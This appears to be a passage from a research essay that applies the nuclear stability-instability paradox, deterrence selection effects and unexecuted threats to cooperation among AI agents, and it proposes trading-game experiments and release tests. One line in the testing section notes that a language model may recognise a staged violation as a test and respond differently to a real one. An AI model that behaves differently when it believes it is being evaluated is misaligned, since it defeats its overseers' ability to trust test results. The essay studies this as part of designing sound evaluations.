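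The political scientist Glenn Snyder gave the best-known statement of the idea in a 1965 essay, writing that greater stability in the balance of nuclear terror means less stability at lower levels of violence. Neither side would start a nuclear war it could not survive, so neither has much to fear from a border fight. In *The Stability-Instability Paradox* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010), Michael Krepon points out that Snyder hedged in the same essay, adding that "one could argue precisely the opposite".

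Thomas Schelling argued the opposite. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram, 2025) opens with a passage in which he wrote that a main consequence of limited war is to raise the risk of a larger one. Soldiers misread maps, warning systems fail, and a strike hits something more important than its target. Robert Jervis set out the paradox in 1984 but finally rejected its conclusion, according to *No paradox here* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021). Jervis thought that a challenger could never be sure of keeping a small conflict under control.

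### When a harsher penalty deters less

One inequality captures the dispute. Let g be the violator's gain from a minor violation, L its loss if the two sides break off completely, and p the chance that the violation provokes such a break. The violation pays if

g > pL.

With g = 2 and L = 100, cheating is worthwhile whenever p is below 2 per cent. These values are roughly those of the running example, a prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.98, where a player gains 2 by cheating once and loses 98 if cooperation ends permanently.

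Doubling L to 200 would halve the threshold to 1 per cent. But this deters more only if p falls by less than half, and p may fall if a break becomes worse for both sides. Suppose the victim loses as much from a break as the violator does. The victim will accept a loss up to some limit to punish the violator, who thinks this limit is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100. The chance that the victim chooses a break is then 1 − L/100.

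| Loss from a break, to each side | Chance that the victim chooses a break | Expected penalty | Expected penalty with a further 1% risk of an accidental break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 50 | 50% | 25.0 | 25.3 |
| 90 | 10% | 9.0 | 9.8 |
| 98 | 2% | 1.96 | 2.9 |

The harshest threat in the table deters least. Without accidents, a violation worth 2 pays only in the bottom row, where a break would be most destructive. A 1 per cent risk of an accidental break makes it unprofitable there too. Snyder's argument is about the victim's choice, and Schelling and Jervis add the risk of a break that nobody chooses. The answer depends on whether p is nearer 1 per cent or 3 per cent, and a handful of international crises is too little evidence to tell.

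A violator may also be able to influence the risk of accident. In Schram's model, this risk grows with the length of the conflict, and evenly matched sides fight for longer. If n is the rate at which accidents turn a war nuclear, α scales the rate at which wars end by conventional means, and w is the defender's chance of winning, the chance of a nuclear exchange is

n / (n + α/(w(1 − w))).

With n = 0.01 and α = 0.25, this is about 1 per cent for an even contest but 0.36 per cent when one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning. Schram concludes that nuclear risk can make states act more decisively rather than more gently, and suggests this helps explain the Soviet repression of the Hungarian Revolution in 1956. A violator that fears accidents may therefore choose a quick violation over a small one.

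### Fear can have the same effect as confidence

The political scientist S. Paul Kapur has argued that *instability* at the nuclear level can encourage minor conflict. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, an unpublished draft by Kroenig and Trager (2015), cites his work for the mechanism, in which a state with stronger conventional forces holds back because the conflict might turn nuclear, and its restraint makes fighting more attractive to the weaker state. Robert Powell built a similar mechanism into a formal model in 2015. Bailo and Goldsmith quote his example, in which the danger of escalation keeps India from using its superior conventional forces and so lets Pakistan pursue low-level conflict.

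The inequality needs another term to show this. Suppose the victim also has a moderate punishment that costs the violator m, and uses it with probability q. The violation now pays if

g > pL + qm.

If a complete break is impossible, p is zero. With q = 0.8 and m = 5, the expected penalty is then 4, which deters a violation worth 2. Suppose instead that any conflict carries a 1 per cent risk of a complete break, with a penalty of 100. This adds 1 to the expected penalty. But if fear of a break leads the victim to use its moderate punishment only one time in ten, the expected penalty falls to 1.5, which is too little to deter the violation.

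Snyder and Kapur would thus both expect minor conflict between nuclear rivals, but for opposite reasons. In Snyder's account, the rivals fight because they are confident the conflict will stay small, whereas in Kapur's the weaker rival attacks because the stronger one lacks that confidence. Observing that nuclear rivals fight is therefore not enough to show which account is right.

### Kargil and the four days of May 2025

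The most-discussed evidence comes from India and Pakistan. Both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The next year, Pakistani troops occupied positions near Kargil, on the Indian side of the Line of Control that divides Kashmir. India drove them back in fighting that killed more than 1,000 people, but did not send its forces across the line.

Scholars disagree about both parts of this account. To explain India's restraint, Kapur cites the Indian army chief of the time, who said that the government wanted international support. Sumit Ganguly replies that a government facing an election and an angry public would not have held back for world opinion, and he attributes the restraint to Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Gerchicoff's *Restraining Kargil* (2013) also attributes the absence of full-scale war to nuclear caution. Bailo and Goldsmith doubt that the available evidence can decide between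 the two explanations.

The evidence that nuclear weapons emboldened Pakistan is even weaker. Kapur quotes the former prime minister Benazir Bhutto as saying that Pakistan saw its nuclear capability as a deterrent to war with India. Bailo and Goldsmith object that a country can believe it has a deterrent without feeling free to attack, and that Bhutto was not in office during the Kargil war. War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* rejects the idea that the nuclear tests led to the war, even though it followed soon after them.

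India and Pakistan fought again in May 2025. *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* (Kimball and Liang, 2025) calls this the worst direct violence between them since Kargil, and the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) gives an early account. On 22 April, gunmen had killed 26 tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, and on 7 May it struck nine sites there, two of them deep in Punjab province, which it had not attacked since 1971. It also used cruise missiles against Pakistan for the first time. Pakistan appears to have shot down several Indian aircraft, and it later fired conventionally armed ballistic missiles. Fewer than 200 people seem to have died in the four days of fighting.

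This was the latest in a series of growing Indian responses. India raided targets just across the Line of Control in 2016 and bombed undisputed Pakistani territory in 2019. The Stimson Center's *Five Key Concepts to Understand the India-Pakistan Crisis* treats the expansion as a sign that the paradox still applies, since both governments believe their crises will not turn nuclear. *Nuclear Opportunism* goes further and concludes from the conflicts of 2025 that nuclear weapons embolden states to use limited force.

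But the two sides also behaved as Schelling would have expected. India avoided Pakistani military targets on the first day, neither side's piloted aircraft crossed into the other's airspace, and both tried to calibrate their actions. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) draws on an earlier account of how such crises end, which stresses each side's confidence that the other will not force it into humiliating defeat or nuclear war. A shared fear of nuclear war sustains this confidence. That fear could therefore make a limited strike seem safe and also keep it limited.

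The crisis also showed how a limited strike can look larger to the other side. India hit the Nur Khan air base, which, according to BusinessWorld, is just over a mile from the body responsible for Pakistan's nuclear planning. Pakistan's foreign minister said the attack left his country no option but to retaliate. Christopher Clary, who wrote the Stimson Center's account of the four days, warned both governments against concluding that they can fight without risking nuclear war.

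None of this establishes that nuclear weapons made the fighting more likely. India and Pakistan had fought in 1947–48, 1965 and 1971, before either had a nuclear arsenal. Evidence for the paradox would have to show more minor conflict than there would have been without the weapons.

### What the conflict data support

Researchers have tried to make that comparison with records of disputes between states. Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, found that when two states both have nuclear weapons, war between them becomes far less likely but they take more risks in less intense disputes. The paradox predicts this pattern.

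Bell and Miller (2013) reran the analysis and found that a computational error had exaggerated the deterrent effect. The abstract of their paper, *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, says earlier work implied that pairs of nuclear-armed states were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight wars. In their own analysis, such pairs were not significantly less likely to do so than other pairs. They were also not more prone to minor conflict, once Bell and Miller accounted for how often the two states clashed before acquiring the weapons. This adjustment matters because states often build nuclear weapons to face enemies they already fight.

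Bailo and Goldsmith criticise both studies for comparing nuclear rivals with every other pair of countries, most of which have nothing to fight about. Instead, they built an artificial comparison for each of three rivalries. For India and Pakistan, they combined other pairs of states whose conflicts had followed a similar course before 1990, the year they count Pakistan as becoming a nuclear power. Egypt and Israel made up 57 per cent of this comparison, and Greece and Turkey 32 per cent. After 1990, conflict between India and Pakistan rose sharply, while conflict in the comparison barely changed.

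The other two rivalries did not fit the pattern. Conflict between China and India stayed close to the comparison after India acquired nuclear weapons, and conflict between North Korea and the United States was below it, although the data cover only four years after North Korea's first nuclear test. The Kashmir insurgency could also explain the India–Pakistan result. Bailo and Goldsmith date its start to 1987, and a comparison built from Egypt, Israel, Greece and Turkey would not reproduce its growth.

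Kroenig and Trager test Snyder's claim more directly, because they compare nuclear pairs with one another. They call a pair stable if each state can reliably deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland. The probability of a dispute was 950 per cent higher in stable pairs than in unstable ones. In their draft, they report that this result survives statistical controls. But there were only 46 disputes between nuclear states from 1950 to 1992, including threats and shows of force, so a few quarrelsome pairs could account for much of the result.

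Counting only direct clashes may miss much minor conflict. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, added a measure of indirect conflict and found it significantly more common between nuclear states. Such conflict includes proxy wars, covert action and cyber operations, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative podcast *The Wars Nuclear Weapons Don't Prevent*. A state that acts through someone else can hope its victim will hesitate to blame it, which lowers p.

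The evidence better supports the weaker version of the paradox, that a grave threat leaves many minor violations undeterred, than the stronger version, that it causes more of them. For example, Beardsley and Asal found in *Nuclear Weapons as Shields* (2009) that opponents of nuclear states were more restrained in using violence, but that nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred.

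### When the only sanction is to end all dealings

Some AI agents may be able to make only grave threats. A purchasing agent might be authorized to cancel a supplier's contract but not to withhold part of a payment, or a marketplace might be able to expel a seller but not fine it. If the supplier overcharges by 2 and cancelling would cost the buyer 100, the buyer has little reason to cancel. States are better placed, since a nuclear power can also answer a raid with a raid.

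The paradox does not apply to every such arrangement. It needs four conditions, which hold to different degrees among agents.

| Condition | Does it hold among AI agents? |
|---|---|
| A break harms the victim far more than a minor violation does | Yes, if the partner is hard to replace; usually not when a large group expels one member |
| The victim has no milder punishment that it would use | Yes, if its rules allow only expulsion; no, if it can stop cooperating for a round |
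| A minor violation is unlikely to cause a break that the victim would not choose | No, if a fixed rule ends dealings at the first offence; uncertain for agents built on language models |
| The violator knows all this | Plausible for an adversary that has tested a copy; doubtful for a newcomer |

The second condition often fails in two-party dealings. In Affonso's games, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always answered a defection with a defection, which hurts a partner without ending the relationship. The third condition fails for a frozen agent that plays grim trigger. Such an agent ends the relationship over any offence it detects, however small, so its threat does not weaken as L rises.

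Language models fall somewhere in between. Jensen and colleagues found inconsistency between identical runs, so a violator can't rule out an extreme response to a trivial offence. That might deter minor violations much as the risk of accidents does in Schelling's account.

If the paradox holds for some agents, minor cheating should increase as two partners come to depend on each other. Early on, each might lose only 50 by leaving, and the table of penalties above implies that overcharging by 2 would be foolish. Once their systems are so closely connected that each would lose 98, the same overcharge becomes profitable, though neither would dare to cheat on a large scale.

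### Small violations in a large market

An agent with many partners can accept losing a few of them in return for what it gains from violations, whereas a nuclear power can't accept an occasional nuclear war. Suppose the agent cheats each of 200 partners once, gaining 2 each time, and each offence has a 1 per cent chance of provoking a break that loses it 100. The agent has an 87 per cent chance of losing at least one partner. On average it loses two, which takes away 200 of the 400 it gained by cheating.

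When all agents reason this way, they all end up worse off. Suppose each of 50 agents cheats each of the others once, and each offence gains the violator 2 while the victim loses 3. Each agent then gains 98 and loses 147, a net loss of 49. Yet none of the 2,450 offences is serious enough to justify a break, in which each side would lose 100. If 1 per cent of offences provoke a break anyway, there will be about 25 breaks, and the average agent will lose another 98. Each offence still benefits the agent that commits it, because others bear most of the harm.

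Adding up the victims' losses does not necessarily justify punishment either. An agent that cheats each of 49 others out of 3 does 147 of harm, but if each victim would lose 100 by breaking with it, they would lose 4,900 in total by driving it out. Punishment can be worthwhile if the offender is easy to replace and the main burden is proving what it did. No victim would give up 100 for proof to prevent a loss of 3, but the 49 could share that burden and come out ahead. They would have to know that the same agent had cheated them all, which may not be obvious if it acts through other agents, as states act through proxies.

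Expulsion from the whole market is a far stronger threat than a break with one partner. An expelled offender would lose 49 relationships worth 100 each, or 4,900 in total, so even a 1 in 2,450 chance of expulsion would offset the gain from a violation worth 2. But the market's operator would have to be willing to expel a valuable member over such a small violation, and an offender that could return under a new name would not lose the full 4,900.

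### An experiment on AI agents

Several of the experiments on AI agents described earlier bear on parts of this problem, but they do not test the paradox. Small price cuts were profitable against Tran and Yu's retaliating models and large ones were not, which fits the weaker version. However, the researchers did not make the gravest punishment harsher to see whether small cuts became more common. Every attack in Chupilkin's games ended the game, so the agents could not choose a minor violation. All the leaders in *AI Arms and Influence* had nuclear weapons, so they cannot be compared with leaders that had none.

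A direct test could use a trading game with an unknown number of rounds. In each round, an agent could deliver in full, deliver slightly short, or keep everything, and its partner could then continue trading or end trade permanently. The researchers would set the loss from ending trade at 10, 50 or 98 and keep the gain from a short delivery at 2. Both sides would bear the loss in half the games, and only the violator would bear it in the rest.

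If the strong version of the paradox is right, then in games where both sides bear the loss, raising it from 50 to 98 should reduce outright theft but increase short deliveries. In games where only the violator bears the loss, both offences should become rarer. Another set of games could add a 1 per cent chance that any short delivery ends the dealings by accident, which Schelling and Jervis would expect to reduce short deliveries. To test Kapur's argument, the researchers could let victims impose a mild penalty and vary the risk that doing so ends all dealings. If he is right, victims should impose the penalty less often as the risk rises, and their partners should cheat more.

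The researchers would need to repeat the test with several models and different wordings, because small changes to a prompt have greatly altered earlier results. About 200 independent games per condition would normally be enough to detect a rise in short deliveries from 10 to 20 per cent of games. The researchers should also measure p directly, by forcing one agent to deliver short and recording how often its partner ends the dealings. Distinguishing a 1 per cent chance from a 2 per cent chance would take about 2,300 forced short deliveries in each condition.

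## What does untested deterrence among states show?

The absence of an attack is poor evidence that a threat works. If a government promises to defend an ally and nobody attacks, the promise may have deterred an enemy, or no enemy may have planned an attack. The supposed attacker's archives might show which is true, but a government that decided against an attack early on may have left no written record of it.

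### Which crises count?

To get around this problem, political scientists have concentrated on crises in which one state openly threatens another's ally and the ally's defender threatens to fight. They call this *immediate deterrence*, as opposed to *general deterrence*, which keeps a challenge from arising. *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon 2002) reviews the best-known dispute about such crises. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett identified 58 of them and judged that the defender's threat had succeeded in 34, or 59 per cent. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein re-examined the same cases, accepted only ten as real tests of deterrence, and found at most two successes.

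The two teams agreed on what success meant but not on how to tell whether a state had seriously intended to attack. Huth and Russett relied on visible behaviour, such as warnings and troop movements. Lebow and Stein (1990), in *Deterrence*, wanted historical evidence of intentions, since governments move troops for many reasons. Huth and Russett (1990), in *Testing Deterrence Theory*, replied that such documents are not available in a number of cases. Their rule is easier to apply consistently, but researchers using it can mistake a bluffing state that backs down for one that was deterred from attacking. Lebow and Stein's rule makes this mistake less likely but excludes most of the recorded cases.

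Researchers can disagree about whether deterrence succeeded even in a well-documented crisis. In 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the land routes to West Berlin but did not attack the city. Huth and Russett counted this as a success for American deterrence, while Alexander George and Richard Smoke counted it as a failure. Huth and Russett say such differences arise because the two pairs of researchers were asking about different actions. Achen and Snidal (1989), in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies*, mention a crisis that researchers classified in three ways. Russett treated the 1958 confrontation over Quemoy, a Taiwanese-held island off the Chinese coast, as a success, George and Smoke treated it as a failure, and Lebow left it out because he did not think it acute enough.

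Huth and Russett also counted fighting as a failure of deterrence only if it caused at least 200 to 250 deaths. They therefore credited Israel with deterring Syria in 1970, although Syrian forces had intervened in Jordan. Under such a rule, an attacker that used salami tactics, making gains in small steps that each stayed below the threshold, could be recorded as successfully deterred many times.

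### Why strong threats can look weak

Achen and Snidal objected to testing deterrence on crises at all, and called the procedures in the leading case studies "so biased as to be useless". General deterrence has already failed by the time a crisis starts, so a sample of crises leaves out the cases where it worked best.

Fearon shows that the bias can even make credible threats look less effective than doubtful ones. A state that expects resistance will start a crisis only if it badly wants what is at stake, so a threat is then unlikely to stop it. But it may also start one hoping for an easy gain if it expects no resistance, and then even a doubtful threat can make it withdraw.

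Suppose 100 states would like a piece of a neighbour's territory. Eighty are opportunists that will not fight for it, and 20 are determined and will. The table compares a neighbour they doubt would resist with one they fear.

| | Doubted neighbour | Feared neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| States that start a crisis | 100 | 10, all determined |
| States that withdraw when the neighbour threatens to fight | 80 | 1 |
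| Apparent success rate of the threat | 80% | 10% |
| Attacks | 20 | 9 |

Judged by crises alone, the doubted neighbour's threats look eight times as effective, yet it suffers more than twice as many attacks.

Fearon finds this pattern in two German decisions. In 1903 Germany was using gunboats to collect debts from Venezuela and did not expect the United States to interfere. President Theodore Roosevelt massed ships in the Caribbean and issued veiled warnings, and Germany accepted arbitration, although it was far from clear that Roosevelt would have fought. In 1914 Germany backed Austria-Hungary against Serbia even though its chancellor thought Russia was about as likely to intervene as not. Russia's mobilisation convinced German leaders that Russia would fight, but they did not back down. Fearon chose these cases to illustrate his argument, so they do not test it.

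The same effect may account for part of the gap between the two counts. Lebow and Stein removed cases in which the threats were weak signs of what either side intended, and Fearon's argument predicts a low success rate among the remaining cases. Fearon still expects a more credible threat to work better when everything else is equal, so a low success rate in these cases wouldn't mean that making a threat more credible causes it to fail.

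Bailo and Goldsmith's objection about pairs with no reason to fight applies to studies of all pairs of states instead of crises. Achen and Snidal give the example of an alliance that seems to reduce the risk of war by 10 per cent. If half the pairs in the sample never had hostile intentions, the true reduction for the other half is 20 per cent. Later researchers have refined the study of crises. *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence* adds compromise as a third outcome, and Signorino and Tarar (2006) use a statistical model in which each state takes account of what the other is likely to do. Neither change lets researchers count the challenges that a threat prevented.

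### Eighty years without a nuclear war

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If the risk of a nuclear war were a constant p a year, the chance of getting through 80 years without one would be (1 − p)⁸⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/80) ≈ 0.037.

The record is therefore compatible, at the 95 per cent level, with any yearly risk up to about 3.7 per cent.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 80 years without a nuclear war | Chance of at least one in an 85-year lifetime |
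|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 8% |
| 1% | 45% | 57% |
| 2% | 20% | 82% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 96% |

The peaceful record is only about twice as likely if the yearly risk of war is 0.1 per cent as if it is 1 per cent, so it is weak evidence for the lower figure. Yet over the lifetime of a child born today, war would be a remote danger at the lower risk and a probable one at the higher.

The calculation treats each year as an independent trial with the same risk. Hellman writes in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that the worst month of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis probably carried more than 10 per cent of all the risk since 1955. If a few crises account for most of the danger, the record contains far fewer than 80 real trials.

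The result also only puts a bound on the risk of war, and doesn't show how much of the peace is due to deterrence. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) describes the theory of the "nuclear revolution", which holds that the destructive power of nuclear weapons suppresses the temptation to escalate at every level. In *Deterrence and the Cold War* (1995), Lebow and Stein say the superpowers were also restrained by their memories of the Second World War and their knowledge that even another conventional war would be far more destructive.

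Fear of nuclear retaliation by the target can't explain all of the restraint. Bennett's *Historical Case Study* lists twelve episodes in which leaders contemplated using nuclear weapons after 1945. In at least eight of them, including the Korean War and the siege of Khe Sanh in Vietnam, the target had no nuclear weapons. Some of these targets had a nuclear-armed patron, which may have deterred an attack, but leaders may also have held back for moral, political or military reasons.

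### Near misses: prudence or luck?

Hellman tries to learn more from the years without nuclear war by asking how close each came to it. He compares them to the record of the Concorde airliner, which had no fatal accidents before its crash in July 2000. But its tyres had failed between 10 and 100 times as often as those of other airliners, and more than a tenth of these failures had pierced a fuel tank. A tyre failure and a pierced tank were the first two of the four steps that led to the crash. Hellman argues that nuclear crises and false alarms are similar warnings, and estimates the risk of nuclear war at roughly 1 per cent a year.

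But the probabilities for individual incidents are little better than guesses. During the Cuban crisis, American ships attacked a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Hellman suggests a 25 per cent chance that the crew would have used it, since one of the two officers involved wanted to. According to the magazine Nautilus, two of three senior officers wanted to fire and the third, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. Because the accounts disagree about how many officers were involved and how many wanted to fire, an estimate based on counting them can't be precise.

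Researchers also disagree about what such incidents show. Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, examined 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and concluded that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge had been careful and that none of the incidents had come very close to disaster. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, suggests there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since 1962. A 2014 study by Chatham House, a British research institute, instead credits luck and individual decisions, often made in disobedience of orders or protocol. *The unbearable lightness of luck* warns that overconfidence in our control of nuclear weapons is dangerous.

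Both sides can cite Arkhipov's refusal. It might show that people with nuclear weapons are careful, or that the world was lucky to have him on that submarine. They disagree about how often another officer in his position would have refused, and one incident isn't enough to estimate that. Bennett also notes that those involved have strong reasons to hide close calls, so the number of known incidents is only a minimum.

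Near misses are often better evidence of the dangers of preparing to retaliate than of whether deterrence works. When a radar wrongly reports an attack, nobody has decided to attack, so there is nothing for the threat to deter. But the false alarm does show a risk of keeping forces ready to respond.

The Cuban crisis also involved a threat that could not deter because its target didn't know about it. As Hellman describes, the Soviet Union had battlefield nuclear weapons in Cuba to repel an invasion, but American leaders did not learn this until decades later. Early in the crisis, most of them, including President Kennedy, favoured air strikes followed by an invasion, and they changed course for reasons unrelated to these weapons. Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, later said that the defenders would almost certainly have used nuclear weapons against an invasion.

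### Two threats that governments did not carry out

In August 2012, President Barack Obama said that the use of chemical weapons in Syria's civil war would cross a red line and change his calculations, but he didn't say what he would do. A year later, a sarin attack in Ghouta, near Damascus, killed many hundreds of people. The American government blamed Syrian forces and prepared air strikes. The British Parliament then voted against taking part, and Obama asked Congress to approve the strikes. Before either house voted, Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons. Syria agreed, joined the treaty that bans them and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals.

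The threat failed to prevent the attack, but it probably helped bring about the disarmament that followed. Obama's defenders add that air strikes would not have removed the stockpile. His critics answer that Syria did not give up everything, and international investigators did hold its government responsible for another sarin attack in April 2017. The United States, by then under President Donald Trump, responded within days by firing 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base. Carrying out the threat did not end the violations either, because a year later, according to investigators, Syrian forces used chlorine in the town of Douma.

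Members of the European Union had agreed to keep their budget deficits below 3 per cent of national income, and those that used the euro faced the threat of eventual fines if they exceeded the limit. Germany had pressed for these rules in the 1990s. In November 2003, both France and Germany were over the limit, and the European Commission asked finance ministers to move them to the last stage before sanctions. The ministers put both cases on hold instead. The European Court of Justice annulled that decision in 2004 but left ministers free to vote against the next step, and in 2005 governments relaxed the rules.

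It is unclear how much this harmed discipline elsewhere. Other countries went over the limit in later years, but revised figures published in 2004 showed that Greece had already been over it for some time. There was also a case against fines, because they increase the deficit of a government already short of money. In 2011 the EU made it harder for ministers to block sanctions. Yet when Spain and Portugal missed their targets in 2016, the Commission itself proposed fines of zero, and the ministers agreed.

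### Does backing down invite the next challenge?

Russia seized Crimea six months after Obama's decision, and critics of the decision often link the two. But Russia had its own reasons to act in Ukraine, and the order of events doesn't show that Obama's decision influenced Russia's. The wider question is whether other states judge a threat by what the threatening state did last time.

Daryl Press (2005), in *Calculating Credibility*, argues that leaders mostly do not judge an opponent's threats by whether it carried out earlier ones. He found that in the crises before the Second World War and those over Berlin and Cuba, leaders looked at the opponent's power and its interests in the current dispute. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines over Berlin and let them pass. On Press's reading, Western leaders still took his threats more seriously as Soviet power grew.

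Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, object that crises are the wrong place to look for the effects of reputation, because a reputation for firmness, if it works, prevents challenges from starting. They compared how often states faced new disputes and found that those that had backed down in the past were more likely to be challenged again. They also argue that past conduct can shape what others believe about a state's interests, so Press's contrast between interests and reputation is partly misleading.

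Fearon's argument helps to reconcile the two findings. A state that starts a crisis has usually taken its opponent's past conduct into account, so its leaders may then talk mainly about troops and the issue at stake. But the statistical result may arise because some states are weak in ways the data don't capture, and so both back down and attract challenges. The evidence makes it reasonable to expect some harm from backing down, but not to assume that one lapse will make all of a state's other threats unbelievable. The chain-store model of reputation, in which a single surrender permanently reveals the store's type, is too extreme to describe states.

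### Who decides to retaliate?

Both the Syrian and the European threats depended on the agreement of several decision-makers. Aambø's model of a four-member coalition helps show how much this affects deterrence. In the model, an attacker gains on average if the chance of retaliation, R, is less than B/(B + C), where B is its gain if nobody retaliates and C is its loss if the coalition does. The table uses the earlier example, in which each member independently votes to punish 60 per cent of real violations and 10 per cent of innocent acts.

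| Votes needed to retaliate | Violations punished | Innocent acts punished | A violation pays if B is more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of four | 97% | 34% | 38 times C |
| Two of four | 82% | 5% | 4.6 times C |
| Three of four | 48% | 0.4% | 0.9 times C |
| All four | 13% | 0.01% | 0.15 times C |
| One named member decides alone | 60% | 10% | 1.5 times C |

Requiring two votes gives the largest gap between the two rates. Aambø reached the same conclusion after testing a range of probabilities, and calls this the majority rule. But the paper defines a majority as more than half, which would be three of the four. Requiring a third vote reduces the share of violations punished from 82 to 48 per cent.

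These results depend on members judging independently, which Aambø admits is unlikely. If all four rely on the same intelligence and always vote alike, the number of votes needed makes no difference. The coalition then punishes 60 per cent of violations and 10 per cent of innocent acts, as one member would alone.

Aambø also assumes that members vote honestly on the evidence. A better rule for combining votes helps little when voters have reasons to spare the offender, as they did in 2003. The ministers had little doubt about the size of the deficits, but each country was barred only from voting on its own case. France could therefore vote on Germany's case and Germany on France's, and other governments knew they might one day want the same leniency.

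### How far does the comparison with AI agents go?

The biggest difference is that a developer can stage violations by running forced-deviation tests on copies of an agent, whereas no government would provoke an attack on itself just to learn whether its forces would respond. Even a million ordinary dealings without cheating could not replace these tests. If the agent punishes every one of 3,000 independent violations, the same arithmetic as for the 80 years gives a 95 per cent upper limit of about 0.1 per cent on its failure rate. The violations would have to vary realistically, since repeating one scenario 3,000 times shows little about how the agent would respond to others.

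Retraining makes an agent's record less durable than a state's. When a state's government changes, its army, treaties and foreign ministry preserve its commitments and the memory of past disputes. A developer can replace an agent's policy overnight, so the way the agent responded last month may not predict how it will respond now. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's result therefore applies to agents only if partners can tell which version they are dealing with.

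National leaders also have a great deal to lose, often including their own lives, which may explain much of their caution in 1962. A trained agent has no comparable stake unless its training or instructions make it act as though it did. In some near misses, restraint came from a person who refused to go along. Hellman recounts that during a 1999 confrontation at Pristina airport in Kosovo, a British general rejected an American superior's order, saying "I'm not starting World War III for you". An agent that follows a fixed rule of punishment would not refuse, and if every copy follows the same rule, replacing one with another would not change the outcome.

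Fearon's selection effect, by contrast, can arise wherever partners choose whom to challenge, not only among states. Suppose a marketplace ranks its agents by how often a cheat backs down after a warning. An agent whose threats are widely believed may score badly because only the most determined cheats challenge it, while one that many think is bluffing may score well because it also attracts opportunists, who back down more easily. Comparing violations per hundred dealings would be fairer, provided both agents deal with similar partners.

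## How can cooperation be made to depend less on untested threats?

A developer can test a threat before release, arrange for partners to see it used, replace it with a safeguard that needs no retaliation, or limit the damage if an agent carries out the threat. Each remedy has drawbacks, and most would also help agents whose cooperation harms others, such as sellers that keep prices high.

### Testing before release

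In the tests described earlier, the developer forces a partner to cheat, trains an adversary to look for the most profitable way to cheat, and pairs the agent with strangers. An agent should have to pass all three, because nearly all the pricing agents in the audit seemed to deter a simple price cut but lost to a planned series of deviations.

If an agent responds well to 60 unfamiliar partners drawn at random from the population it will meet, we can be 95 per cent confident that it would respond badly to fewer than 5 per cent of that population. This limit doesn't apply to a hostile partner, because it isn't drawn at random. An adversary's failure to find a profitable way of cheating doesn't prove that none exists, unless the agent is simple enough for this to be calculated exactly. A language model may also recognise a staged violation as a test and respond differently to a real one.

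Passing a test can deter a partner only if the partner knows the result. The developer would have to publish it, and partners would need a way to confirm which version of the agent they are dealing with.

The tests should include groups as well as pairs. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson argues that a group of agents may lack safety properties that each member has. Anderson found hardly any tests of several agents together in system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. The exceptions were some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5 and a game called Vending Bench Arena, in which models run competing businesses.

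### Small rules that keep enforcement visible

Partners will trust a threat more if they have seen it carried out, but grave violations may be too rare to provide much evidence. Suppose one dealing in 10,000 involves a grave violation and one in 100 a minor one. In 1,000 dealings, there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody commits a grave violation, while onlookers can expect to see about ten minor ones. If members punish all ten, an onlooker that began with no idea how often they punish should put the chance that they will punish the next minor violation at about 92 per cent.

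*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) uses this idea to explain why human groups enforce so many rules that seem to serve no purpose, such as dress codes. The paper calls these *silly rules*. Breaking one harms nobody directly, but the group's reaction shows whether it still enforces its rules.

In their model, members of a group meet in pairs, where one is the possible victim of an offence and the other is a bystander. Some members are punishers, which lose a small amount at every meeting by signalling that they would punish an offender. An outsider then breaks the rule unless the bystander is a punisher. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the outsider complies and loses 1 when the outsider breaks it. Membership is therefore worthwhile only if more than half the members are punishers, leaving aside what punishers lose by signalling.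 If the rule is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses, but it still learns whether the bystander is a punisher.

The researchers simulated groups of 100 members, 60 per cent of them punishers. At first, each member was as confident as if it had already met 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers, so a few bad meetings made little difference. The researchers then reduced this confidence to the equivalent of only two earlier meetings. There was now a 16 per cent chance that the next two members it met would both be non-punishers. It would then estimate the share of punishers at 30 per cent and have reason to leave a group that was worth staying in.

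Silly rules let members correct such mistakes while losing little. When nine in ten meetings concerned silly rules, members could observe a bystander ten times for every meeting that mattered to them. About three quarters of these groups survived for 250 time steps, each equivalent to one important meeting, and they kept 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members. When the researchers lowered the true share of punishers to 40 per cent, groups with many silly rules collapsed sooner, which was the better outcome because their members now gained by leaving.

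However, the signals must reduce a punisher's payoff only slightly. If each signal reduces it by 0.02, a punisher in a group where nine in ten meetings are silly loses 0.2 for every important meeting, which is worth only 0.1 to it on average. With a reduction this large, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly even when their members were confident about the share of punishers.

The model also assumes that a member that punishes breaches of silly rules will punish breaches of important ones. An agent that gives up 0.02 to enforce a rule about the format of messages might not give up 10 to punish theft. Silly rules are most informative when agents must give up about as much to enforce them as to enforce important ones, but agents then also give up a lot to maintain them. In the model, signals are always honest and no punishment ever takes place. Real agents could bluff, so onlookers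 would need to see some actual penalties.

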